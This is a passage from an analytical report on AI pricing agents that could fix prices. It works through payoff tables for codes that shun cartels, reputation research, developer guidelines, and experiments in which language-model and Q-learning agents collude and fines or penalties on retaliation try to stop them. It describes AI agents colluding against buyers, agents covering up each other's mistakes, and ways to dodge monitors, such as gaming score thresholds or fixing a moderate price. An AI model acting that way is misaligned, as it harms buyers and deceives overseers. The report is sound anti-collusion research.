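The cartel's benefits would equal its harms only if a unit of profit did about 1.7 times as much good as a unit of consumer surplus. That could happen if the sellers were much poorer than the buyers, because people generally benefit less from an extra unit of resources the more they already have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the owners are richer than their customers, the cartel is, for the same reason, worse than the figure of 0.159 suggests.

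The competitive price may also be unfair to poor sellers. Two coffee growers might compete so hard that neither earns a decent living, while their customers are comfortably off. The welfare test for collusion uses the competitive outcome as its benchmark, so it would class a price agreement between the growers as collusion. Rule consequentialists don't need that benchmark, because they can compare the effects of the competitive and agreed prices directly. Giving extra weight to the growers, they may find that the agreement does more good than harm.

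Even so, this would be an expensive way to help the growers. In the running market example, customers would lose 0.388 for the growers to gain 0.229, while a direct payment would give the growers the same gain and cost customers only 0.229. The growers' case is strongest when no such payment is available.

It would be easier to allow poor sellers to fix prices if different groups could have different codes. Hooker and Fletcher say that Hooker's theory assumes the same basic rules for everyone, but some rule consequentialists reject that assumption. An exception for poor sellers would need a reliable check on who was poor, because every cartel would have a reason to claim the exception. A separate code for all sellers would not justify copy-matching, because the code's effects on buyers would still count. Justifying it would require leaving buyers out of the calculation, which is a different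 proposal from giving sellers their own rules.

### Buyers with agents of their own

If every household had a shopping agent, sellers could argue that this met Goodin's condition and left their own agents free to press their principals' claims. But Goodin also counts people as unprotected if their protector is unwilling or unable to protect them. A shopping agent that finds both products priced at 1.93 can only pay or go without, unless a great many other households' agents join it in a boycott.

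A large customer is better able to protect itself. A car manufacturer whose two steel suppliers fix their prices can look for a supplier abroad or help a new one enter the market. The sellers' appeal to loyalty is more convincing in this case, though the total would still fall if the cartel succeeded.

If all the buyers could bargain effectively, they could pay the sellers to charge 1.00. That would raise the total only from 1.161 to 1.176, so ordinary competition already achieves almost the same total without negotiation.

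Competition authorities are the closest thing most buyers have to an advocate, but they often can't act without proof of an agreement. Goodin suggests that swimmers who want no duty to rescue others must make sure there is a lifeguard. By analogy, firms that want their agents to serve only the firms' interests should support an authority that can protect buyers from those agents.

### Whether a high price wrongs anyone

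Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think an agent must not deceive or threaten outsiders or steal from them, but has no duty to make them better off. They would argue that nobody has a right to buy at 1.47, and that buyers who dislike a price of 1.93 don't have to buy. A single owner of both products could charge the same price without wronging anyone, so on this view two owners can too.

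Goodin describes a version of this view in his account of the mutual-benefit society, a model of special duties that he rejects. Its members owe outsiders no share of the benefits they create, but they must not make outsiders bear their burdens. A cartel breaks that rule if a higher price counts as a burden on buyers, but not if it is just a smaller benefit. Buyers who pay 1.93 are worse off than they would be under competition, but still better off than if the products didn't exist.

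Rule consequentialists would answer by comparing the effects of two permissions. Letting each firm set its own price generally works well, because firms know their own costs and rivals keep their prices in check. Letting firms bind one another's prices removes that check. The comparison with a single owner doesn't show that the cartel is harmless either, because combined ownership would also reduce the total by 0.159. That loss is a reason to have rules against some mergers.

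This answer will not persuade someone who denies that consequences determine what is wrong. But even a duty limited to avoiding wrongs rules out some cooperation between agents. For example, AI systems that cover up each other's mistakes deceive the people who rely on their checks, and deception is wrong on almost any view, whatever its overall benefits and harms.

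## A code that cooperates only with codes that protect third parties

Regan's rule requires an agent to pursue the good of everyone, which few firms would accept. A less demanding code could leave the agent loyal to its own principal but have it cooperate only with counterparties whose codes would cooperate in return and would not join in leaving outsiders below the competitive benchmark.

The second condition is a *third-party clause*. Nobody appears to have published the full rule, but some proposals come close to parts of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above some level of capability without safeguards, so long as others do the same. That would protect outsiders, but each agent would check only whether the others also refrain. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes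 work on *safe Pareto improvements*, which restrict commitments in ways that can't harm any party. However, this guarantee covers only the players in the game, not buyers who submit no program.

### Abstaining, shunning and strict codes

A third-party clause becomes useful when sellers can cooperate in harmless ways as well as by fixing prices, because an agent can then withhold the harmless cooperation from a cartel's members. If sellers could cooperate only by fixing prices, a code that always charged 1.47 would protect buyers just as well.

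Suppose each pair of sellers could share charging points for their delivery vans, a project that is worth g to each seller and harms nobody. Fixing the price at 1.93 is worth d to each, which is half the joint gain of 0.229, or about 0.115. Sellers might run any of four codes:

- A *cartel code* joins the project with anyone willing, and fixes the price with anyone willing.
- An *abstaining code* always charges the competitive price, but joins the project with anyone willing.
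- A *shunning code* charges the competitive price and refuses to join the project with a cartel code.
- A *strict code* does the same, and also refuses any code that would join the project with a cartel code.

The table shows what a seller earns on top of its competitive profit, leaving out the strict code for now.

| | Rival runs a cartel code | Rival runs an abstaining code | Rival runs a shunning code |
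|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartel code** | d + g | g | 0 |
| **Abstaining code** | g | g | g |
| **Shunning code** | 0 | g | g |

An abstaining code gives firms that use cartel codes no reason to switch. A cartel code earns g against an abstaining rival, the same as an abstaining code would, and d more against another cartel code. A firm that switched from the cartel code to the abstaining code would protect its own customers but give up d × the share of cartel codes.

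### How many agents must shun

Suppose a share s of agents run the shunning code, the rest run the cartel code, and agents meet in random pairs. A shunning code expects to earn s × g, and a cartel code expects (1 − s) × (d + g). Shunning therefore pays better when

s × g > (1 − s) × (d + g)

which is the same as

s > (d + g) / (d + 2g).

| Value of the project to each seller | Share of shunning codes needed |
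|---|---|
| 0.0115 (a tenth of d) | 92% |
| 0.115 (equal to d) | 67% |
| 0.23 (twice d) | 60% |
| 1.15 (ten times d) | 52% |

A firm loses more by being excluded from a more valuable project, but the threshold never falls below one half, because cartel codes can carry out the project with one another. Even if fines wiped out the gain from fixing prices, both groups would offer the same project, so a firm would do best to join the larger group.

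Either group is stable once it is large enough. The first firm to adopt the shunning code among cartel codes gives up d + g in every meeting, or 0.23 if the project is worth as much as the cartel. The first firm to adopt the cartel code among shunning codes gives up g.

Exchanging the delivery data described earlier in the report would be a poor project for this purpose. The exchange is worth only 0.008 to each seller if they then compete, but about 0.152 if they also fix the price. With those figures, an agent gains from shunning only if about 95% of agents do it.

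Random pairing may make the clause look more effective than it is. Suppose half of each agent's meetings are with its own kind and the other half are random. With g equal to d, a cartel code surrounded almost entirely by shunning codes would still earn 0.23 in half its meetings, or 0.115 on average. A shunning code would also earn 0.115, so shunning would never earn more. The clause works only if cartel members need partners outside the cartel.

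Shunning also wastes good projects. When a shunning code meets a cartel code, the two sellers together earn 0.23 less than if an abstaining code had met the cartel code. That loss is larger than the 0.159 by which one cartel reduces total welfare. If half of all agents shun, the average loss per pair is 0.115 from abandoned projects and 0.040 from cartels. Shunning is worthwhile only if it persuades enough firms to give up the cartel code.

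A firm could limit its early losses by making the clause conditional on how many others adopt it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitments from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. Firms could agree to run the abstaining code at first and start shunning once, say, 70% of agents had signed up. Early adopters would then keep all their projects. But they would still forgo the gains from price-fixing, so customers or regulators might have to give them another reason to join.

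### Shunning those who fail to shun

A firm that dislikes cartels can earn more by abstaining than by shunning them. The abstaining code earns g in every meeting, while the shunning code loses g whenever it meets a cartel code. Firms would therefore be tempted to abstain and leave the shunning to others. If enough of them did, cartel codes would have plenty of partners again.

The strict code removes this temptation by refusing abstaining codes as well. In a market with only strict and abstaining codes, each kind earns g only from its own kind, so the strict code does better once more than half of agents run it. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, might similarly drive them out of a population, making it harder for defectors to survive. The strict code merely refuses to work with abstaining codes, but that is still harsh on firms that never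 overcharged anyone.

It also leads to a regress. The strict code still accepts the shunning code, which accepts the abstaining code, which accepts the cartel code. A stricter code would have to refuse the shunning code, an even stricter one would have to refuse the strict code, and so on. A single self-referring condition could replace the series. A code with this condition would join the project only with codes that would join in return, would not join a cartel, and apply the condition to all other codes.

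The requirement to join in return could create a deadlock between two codes, but Critch and colleagues show that this can be avoided. Their program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's cooperation. As with FairBot, Löb's theorem implies that two copies cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

The requirement to treat everyone else correctly is harder, because it covers every code the counterparty might meet. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether it meets this requirement. A code could still accept only programs whose text makes the answer easy to prove. Critch and colleagues' DUPOC does something like this for ordinary cooperation. It cooperates with any program that always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify, so it rewards programs for rewarding others, but it doesn't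 take outsiders into account.

Firms could also write the condition as a short standard module and route every request for cooperation through it. Each code would check the other for an exact copy of the module. This would be less brittle than matching whole programs, because the rest of each program could differ, but each code would also have to confirm that nothing in the other bypassed the module.

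### What research on reputation adds

People often decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others. Researchers call this *indirect reciprocity* and usually model it with the donation game. A donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b, and observers then judge the donor good or bad. The pair may never meet again, but the donor's reputation affects whether others help it later.

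Judging only whether the donor helped is not enough, as *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) explains. A donor that refused to help a cheat would look like a cheat itself. Observers must also consider the recipient's reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa combined 16 rules for acting with 256 rules for judging, and *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations both sustained high levels of cooperation and resisted invasion by other strategies. Researchers call them the *leading eight*. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) lists what they have in common:

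- A good player that helps a good player stays good.
- Any player that refuses to help a good player becomes bad.
- A good player that refuses to help a bad player stays good.
- A bad player that helps a good player becomes good again.

The third feature is the principle behind shunning. The fourth suggests that agents should readmit a firm once it gives up its cartel code. A clause that checks only the firm's current code would do this automatically, though the firm would keep its past cartel profits.

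The leading eight norms differ on how to judge a good player that helps a bad one, as do the shunning code and the strict code. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a forgiving norm under which any action towards a bad player earns a good reputation. Under Stern Judging, another of the eight, helping a bad player makes the helper bad. Both norms can sustain cooperation in the donation game, so cooperation there doesn't require agents to shun those that help bad players.

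But in that game, a donor saves c by refusing to help a bad recipient, whereas a code that shuns a cartel code loses g. The firm needs some other reason to accept that loss. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) includes a closer parallel, in which donors can give up some of their own payoff to punish bad players and keep their good reputation. These norms sustain cooperation at lower ratios of benefit to cost than the leading eight, unless punishing takes too much of the donor's payoff.

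Cartel codes also differ from the defectors in the donation game, who never help and so earn nothing from one another. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) calculated in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* that, for any of 16 norms, players who help selectively can spread among such defectors only if their share exceeds a threshold of at least c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If c is 1 and b is 10, that threshold could be as low as 10%. Cartel codes cooperate very profitably with one another, so codes that shun them can spread only if their share exceeds a threshold of at least 50%. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* notes that researchers have rarely studied indirect reciprocity in dilemmas other than the donation game, which is a reason not to rely on the leading eight here.

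In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated players who could cheat and could punish anyone they saw cheating. The norm against cheating usually failed, because punishing others lowered a player's own score. Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, which let players also punish anyone who had seen cheating and done nothing. The norm then held in all five runs. The strict code relies on the same mechanism, and both need enough willing punishers at the start. When José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005, they found that the norm often collapsed in much longer runs.

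The philosopher Peter Danielson came closer to conditional code in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. He wrote programs that could read one another and had them play the prisoner's dilemma, with no outsiders to protect. His "reciprocal cooperator" worked much like PrudentBot. It cooperated only with programs whose cooperation was conditional, and it exploited those that cooperated with everyone.

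### Checking how a code treats outsiders

A seller can learn from experience whether its partner contributes to a joint project. It has much less reason to notice whether the partner overcharges strangers, and the strangers may not notice either. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* stresses that indirect reciprocity works only if reliable information about reputations is available. The seller could read its partner's code instead of relying on reputation, but it would need to predict how that code would treat new partners and buyers.

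Mistakes make shunning less attractive. Suppose each agent judges the other's code correctly 88% of the time and errors are independent. The 88% is the best score in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's reading test, and the real task is probably harder. Two shunning codes then carry out only 77% of their projects, because both must approve, and a shunning code wrongly approves a cartel code 12% of the time. When g equals d, the share of agents that must shun rises from 67% to 74%.

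The strict code would spread the damage from each mistake. If an agent wrongly accepted one cartel code, others might refuse to work with that agent, and then with anyone who kept working with it. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) describes an even harsher norm, under which a good player that meets a bad one loses its good reputation whether it helps or refuses.

An agent that read the other agent's code perfectly would still miss a cartel that the firm runs some other way. A seller could negotiate the charging points through an agent that doesn't collude while its managers fix prices by phone or a second agent fixes them. The clause would have to cover everything the firm does in the market, which no agent can verify by reading one program.

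Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene. The threat to shun is weak if managers can switch off the clause whenever a profitable cartel member offers a project. But removing that option also prevents them from correcting the clause when it shuns the wrong firm.

### Which benchmark, and whose losses

The agents need to agree on the competitive price. If they put it at 1.60 instead of 1.47, two codes with the clause could both charge 1.60 and accept each other. Each seller would gain about 0.05 and buyers would lose 0.12. Sellers would favour the higher estimate, so somebody else should make it. If each firm made its own estimate, a seller that honestly thought 1.50 was competitive might look like a cartel member to one that estimated 1.47. The clause would need some tolerance for such differences, and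 sellers could use it to raise prices slightly.

The benchmark is also ambiguous when cooperation lowers costs. Suppose the two sellers exchange delivery data, cut their unit cost to 0.9 and keep charging 1.47. Buyers are no worse off than before the exchange, but competition would have lowered the price to 1.38. Each seller therefore earns 0.27 instead of 0.231, and buyers get none of the 0.088 that competition would have given them. To prevent this, the clause has to compare the outcome with what competition would produce after the exchange, so the benchmark must change with every new project.

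A clause that protects outsiders has to exclude losses caused by a rival's better or cheaper product. If the data exchange lowers prices, a third seller loses customers, and that seller is an outsider too. A clause that protected every outsider from every loss would therefore forbid the two sellers to lower their prices.

Other losses should count, but nobody has listed them. A clause about prices would miss the residents woken by the delivery firms' lorries. Listing noise as a harm would help them, but not the next group that nobody thought of. A general ban on harming outsiders would cover everyone, but two agents could read it differently, and a counterparty would struggle to prove that a code complied. A list that an outside body updates when people complain seems the better compromise, though it would protect each new group only after somebody had been harmed.

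### Boycotts in the name of outsiders

Sellers could use the clause against competitors. Suppose a newcomer charges 1.30, and two established sellers refuse to share charging points with it. They say they are protecting third parties because the low price endangers local repair shops. If the newcomer can't operate without the charging points, its customers lose the low price.

In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members refused to sell clothes to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Guild said it was fighting piracy, but the Court held that this did not justify the boycott. Firms that jointly adopted a shunning code could face the same objection, even if they sincerely meant to protect third parties. A shunning clause is harder to abuse if only prices above the benchmark can trigger it, because then nobody can use it to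 punish a discounter.

A cartel could also shun sellers that won't fix prices by refusing them the charging points. With g equal to d, this would pay better than competing once cartel members made up more than a third of the market, because each successful partnership also brings them the gain from the higher price. Hammond and colleagues note more broadly that commitment devices can serve coercion. For example, ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

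### Cartels with social aims

Sellers may also claim that a cartel itself helps outsiders. Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov (2024), in *Green antitrust conundrum*, describe how guidelines from the European Commission and several national authorities let competitors cooperate for environmental goals. Supporters argue that clean technology can be too expensive for one firm, and that the first firm to adopt it may lose customers to dirtier, cheaper rivals. Under a 2013 energy agreement, the Dutch government exempted energy companies from some antitrust rules so they could coordinate investment in renewable power.

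The Commission sets four conditions. The agreement must bring real efficiency gains, such as less pollution, and the firms must have no other way to achieve them. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, and some competition must remain. The consumer condition resembles a third-party clause, but the guidelines also count benefits to people outside the market, which makes a high price easier to justify. If two sellers charged 1.93 to pay for cleaner production, buyers would lose 0.388. Outsiders as a whole would be worse off unless the cleaner air was worth at least that much to the public, and the people who breathed it might not be the buyers who paid for it.

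Firms know their costs better than a regulator does, so they can exaggerate them. In Hashimzade and colleagues' model, clean technology is either cheap or expensive, and only the firms know which. They need a high price to pay for expensive technology, but if the technology is cheap, a high price is a cartel price. An inspector who sees a high price can pay for an investigation, and firms caught exaggerating pay a fine larger than their gain. But if the inspector believes the technology is probably expensive, investigating isn't worth the cost, so firms with cheap technology can always overcharge.

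A commitment to investigate every high price would deter all such firms, but the inspector would also have to pay to investigate honest ones. When the inspector is unsure about the cost, the commitment is worth making only if investigations are expensive enough. An inspector free to choose would rarely pay for an expensive investigation, and firms, knowing this, would cheat more often. An agent's code could contain the same kind of commitment by accepting no social exemption without an independent check of the costs.

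Critics quoted by Hashimzade and colleagues expect such exemptions to produce "green inflation" and encourage firms to overstate their environmental credentials, while competition would push firms to find cheaper technology. Hashimzade and colleagues also cite models by Maarten Pieter Schinkel and co-authors in which collusion on production improves welfare and sustainability, but collusion on green investment does not. This finding counts against the third-party clause, which allows joint investment and forbids price-fixing. Higher margins presumably give each firm more reason to invest, whereas firms that plan their investment together can agree to invest less. A clause that allowed every joint project that looked harmless could therefore slow the clean technology it was meant to encourage.

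### What AI developers have published

The companies that build language models publish their own codes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. In discussing misaligned goals, it treats a third party as someone who might mislead the model, for instance with malicious instructions hidden on a website. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions the model follows, and that a model working independently should carefully control its side effects in the real world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes concerning third parties or other agents for the August 2026 update.

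OpenAI also says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because doing so would put OpenAI in the position of judging morality very broadly. The same objection applies to a third-party clause that covers every kind of harm, but it is weaker against a clause that covers only price-fixing, which is already illegal when firms agree to it.

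Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. When its principals' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The document also says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law.

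Claude's treatment of other AI agents depends partly on how they behave. It should be courteous to them if they are courteous too, and it may be suspicious of agents that are adversarial or show ill intent. This guidance doesn't specify whether ill intent towards third parties counts, so it neither requires nor rules out shunning a cartel's agent.

In other respects, these rules resemble the abstaining code. Anthropic's hard constraints, a short list of things Claude must never do, limit Claude's own actions and don't direct it to stop others from doing the same things. If Claude discovers wrongdoing during a task, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone. Anthropic's reasons include Claude's limited knowledge of the situation and the risk that someone is deceiving it. Both reasons also count against letting an agent punish firms for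 what it believes they do to outsiders.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because people who write rules often fail to anticipate new situations. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. An agent that relies on judgment might notice the residents whom a list of harms left out, but a counterparty would find it much harder to verify in advance that the agent would protect them.

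## Experiments with rules against collusion

A developer can write a third-party clause into an agent's code, but an agent told to maximise profit may not follow it. In 2026, researchers tested written rules against collusion on language models and compared them with fines and new competition. Others changed how pricing algorithms learn, so that the algorithms lost money when they retaliated against a rival. The written rules had the least predictable effects.

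### Two firms that could divide a market

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make products A and B. One firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. If the firms together made Q units of a product, its price was 100 − Q/2 dollars.

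Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for $63.33, and each firm would earn $1,444 a round. If each firm instead made only its lower-cost product, it would do best to make 60 units and sell them for $70, earning $1,800. Compared with competition, the firms together would gain $711 a round and buyers would lose $889.

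The agents kept notes but couldn't message each other. The experiment had three conditions:

- *No rule.* The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit.
- *A constitution.* The prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that somebody might be monitoring the agents, but nobody enforced it.
- *Sanctions.* A program watched both firms' output for signs of collusion, such as one firm taking over a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it. Both agents saw their status every round, with advice on how to recover.

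Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that sanctions deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of being caught, S the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ the gain from colluding. Here the gain is $356 a round. If S is one fine at the lowest rate, 35% of $1,800, the program must catch the firm at least 56% of the time. At the highest rate, 20% is enough.

They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. There were 15 runs for each pairing in each condition, and the average scores were:

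| Models running the two firms | No rule | Constitution | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

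Severe collusion occurred in half of all runs without a rule, 44% with the constitution and 6% with sanctions. The constitution seemed to reduce severe collusion with Grok and increase it with GPT-5 Mini, though with 15 runs each, chance may account for part of both changes.

Reading about the sanctions was not enough to make the agents comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, usually for the first time around round 5, and imposed 427 fines in all. The firms' total profit was 16% lower than without a rule, probably partly because of the fines.

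### Specialising isn't the same as overcharging

The scores measure how the firms divided production, which doesn't reliably show what buyers paid. In an earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to reproduce, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split would count as severe collusion, but with 85 units of each product on the market, the price would be $57.50, below the competitive level.

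The opposite error is also possible. If each firm made 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other, both products would sell for the monopoly price of $70. Each firm would earn $1,580, but the score would be 0 because the firms would be slightly less specialised than competing firms would be.

The program also looked for the same patterns that the score measures, and it sent firms notices with advice to diversify. Lower scores therefore show that the agents responded to the sanctions and advice, but not that buyers paid less. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice, because agents under the constitution received no feedback. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing.

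### A warning, a hidden penalty and a new seller

Abdullah Garra measured prices directly in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. He repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using both the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt, and then tried three interventions. Each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds. The average prices over the last 50 rounds were:

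| Intervention | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. It removed more than half of the overcharge under the profit prompt. If both sellers charged the average price, consumer surplus would rise from about 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.715 under competition. The difference between the two prompts was still 0.13. It was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs are too few to show that it had disappeared.

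The penalty was a detection probability multiplied by a running total of damages. The probability stayed at 2% while prices were near the competitive level, and rose if prices remained high over 25 rounds or increased suddenly. Damages grew with every unit sold at a price above 1.47 and shrank by 10% a round. If both sellers kept charging 1.93, a penalty of 0.163 would eventually cut each seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.174, which is less than the 0.223 each would earn by competing.

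A more moderate cartel would still pay off. Under the same formula, two sellers that both charged about 1.65 would each keep about 0.269. The agents didn't find this price, perhaps because nobody told them about the penalty and they saw only their reduced profits. Garra searched their plans for words such as "fine" and "penalty" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

By the end, the penalty took 4.7% of gross profit from sellers with the profit prompt and 1.6% from those with the undercutting prompt. This penalty would be harder to apply outside a simulation because the regulator would have to know the competitive and monopoly prices. It would also have to deduct money every round, whereas real fines usually follow a long investigation.

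The third seller picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. Its presence alone lowers the competitive price to 1.39, so only part of the fall in prices came from the agents colluding less. It was the most expensive intervention, because somebody has to run a real business that takes customers from the existing sellers. Garra doubts that regulators should aim for prices below the competitive level, though buyers would have little reason to object unless sellers left the market.

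He also reports that all three interventions reduced talk of price wars in the agents' plans. But the count without intervention (1,610 sentences) appears to come from 42 runs, and the other counts from 14 runs each. If so, mentions per run hardly changed with the warning, increased with the penalty, and clearly fell only with the third seller.

### One instruction that worked too well

Keppo and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid collusion, which didn't explain how to do so. Two patient agents then settled at 1.04, just above cost. That price would be good for buyers, but each seller would earn only about 0.02. In a pairing where one agent had less market data, the price was 1.44, close to the competitive level.

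These results show that *Institutional AI* is too broad in claiming that prohibitions don't bind agents whose incentives favour collusion. The experiments used different models, markets and wording, so it is unclear why one rule had little effect and another pushed prices far below the competitive level. The constitution told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, which may have weakened its prohibitions. A developer would have to test a clause on each model and check for prices that are too low as well as too high.

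### Charging an algorithm for retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja change what Q-learners learn and leave the market unchanged. They start from Abreu's simple penal codes, in which each deviation triggers a set punishment. For such a code to sustain a cartel, a seller's price must depend on whether its rival has just undercut it. Their method, CURB, measures this dependence and penalizes the seller for it.

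Suppose seller 2 charges 1.93 with probability 0.95 after seller 1 has charged 1.93, but only with probability 0.10 after seller 1 has undercut. Otherwise it charges 1.47. The *total variation distance* between these two patterns is half the sum of the differences in probability:

½ × (|0.95 − 0.10| + |0.05 − 0.90|) = 0.85

A seller that ignores its rival has a distance of 0. CURB trains each algorithm on

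profit − λ × distance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 20% of the monopoly profit, seller 2's readiness to retaliate costs it 0.057 a round. It can avoid the charge by behaving the same way whatever seller 1 does, but then seller 1 can undercut it safely.

This could leave both sellers charging 1.93 whatever the other does, without either learning that undercutting is now profitable. CURB therefore also adds five invented experiences to each algorithm's memory every 100 rounds, in which the algorithm undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond.

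### What the guarantee covers

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a penal code can't work without a minimum amount of dependence:

ε* = (1 − δ) × Δ / (highest profit − lowest profit)

where Δ is the difference in future profit between keeping to the path and being punished. If λ exceeds

(highest profit − lowest profit) / (ε* − 2α)

where α is the error rate in classifying price cuts, learning can't settle on a penal code that punishes anyone. The reason is that even if the seller lost the largest possible amount of profit by giving up retaliation, it would save more in penalties.

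If the punishment in the two-price market is a permanent return to 1.47, ε* is 0.114 / 0.25, or about 0.46. With no classification errors, λ must then exceed 0.25 / 0.46, or about 0.55, which is more than the monopoly profit of 0.337. In the experiments, λ was never more than half the monopoly profit, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

The proof applies to two sellers with a finite set of prices and fixed rules of behaviour, and it assumes that α is less than half of ε*. It doesn't guarantee that learning will converge, or that prices will be competitive if it does. There is no guarantee for the false memories.

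CURB still worked well in the tests. With two Q-learners and a penalty λ of 20% of the monopoly profit, the profit gain fell from 88% to 0.3% and prices fell from about 1.82 to 1.47. A penalty of 5% had almost no effect. At 20%, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly and the false memories alone hardly reduced it, so CURB needed both, including the part without a guarantee.

With three sellers, or with two firms in a Cournot market, it took a penalty of 50% to bring the profit gain close to zero. CURB also substantially reduced collusion between algorithms based on small neural networks. When Sivachandran and Paleja forced one seller to cut its price, a rival trained with the penalty alone didn't react, whereas an ordinary Q-learner cut its price too.

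The method penalizes honest sellers too. The distance measures how often a seller changes its price in response to a rival, not by how much. A seller that always answers a price cut by lowering its price from 1.50 to 1.48 receives the same penalty as one that starts a price war. Firms would also have to install CURB in their own software and give up their cartel profits, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

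### If the algorithms weren't enforcing a cartel

Sivachandran and Paleja assume, based on Calvano and colleagues' experiments, that colluding Q-learners follow a penal code. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found evidence against this. When they forced one trained seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it did when it was undercut. A penal code also has to be an equilibrium, but in all but one pair, at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy.

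CURB may still lower prices for another reason. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that collusion survives because the algorithms never try the deviations that would be profitable, and the false memories make undercutting look attractive. The memories had little effect by themselves, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. A single price cut was usually unprofitable in their pairs of algorithms, so real experience would soon have contradicted the false memories.

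### What a developer could use

Developers can put a clause against collusion in a model's prompt, or train the model to follow it. *Institutional AI* tested only a prompt, so its constitution's failure doesn't show that a trained clause would fail. The clause would probably work better if it specified what the agent should do instead of colluding, such as choosing the most profitable price on the assumption that its rival's price won't change. This would protect buyers without pushing the price down to cost.

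Refusing to share a project with a cartel's agent is also a sanction. If language models respond to it as they did to fines, many will change their behaviour only after losing some projects. Until then, agents that shun cartels would also have to go without the projects they refuse to share.

The clause is harder to combine with a penalty on retaliation, because shunning is a reaction to how others behave. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can choose which actions count as defection and so target only coordination that harms third parties. They didn't test this in their experiments, where they counted any price below the recent median, or any output above it, as a defection.

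None of these studies involved agents that read each other's code. CURB would miss two sellers with the copy-matching code, because each charges 1.93 whatever the other charged in the last round, so their distance is 0. A penalty based on prices would still apply to them. Under Garra's formula, sellers that met repeatedly would earn less at 1.93 than by competing, so they would have no reason to install that version of the code. But they could set the price in the code to 1.65 instead and keep 0.269 each.
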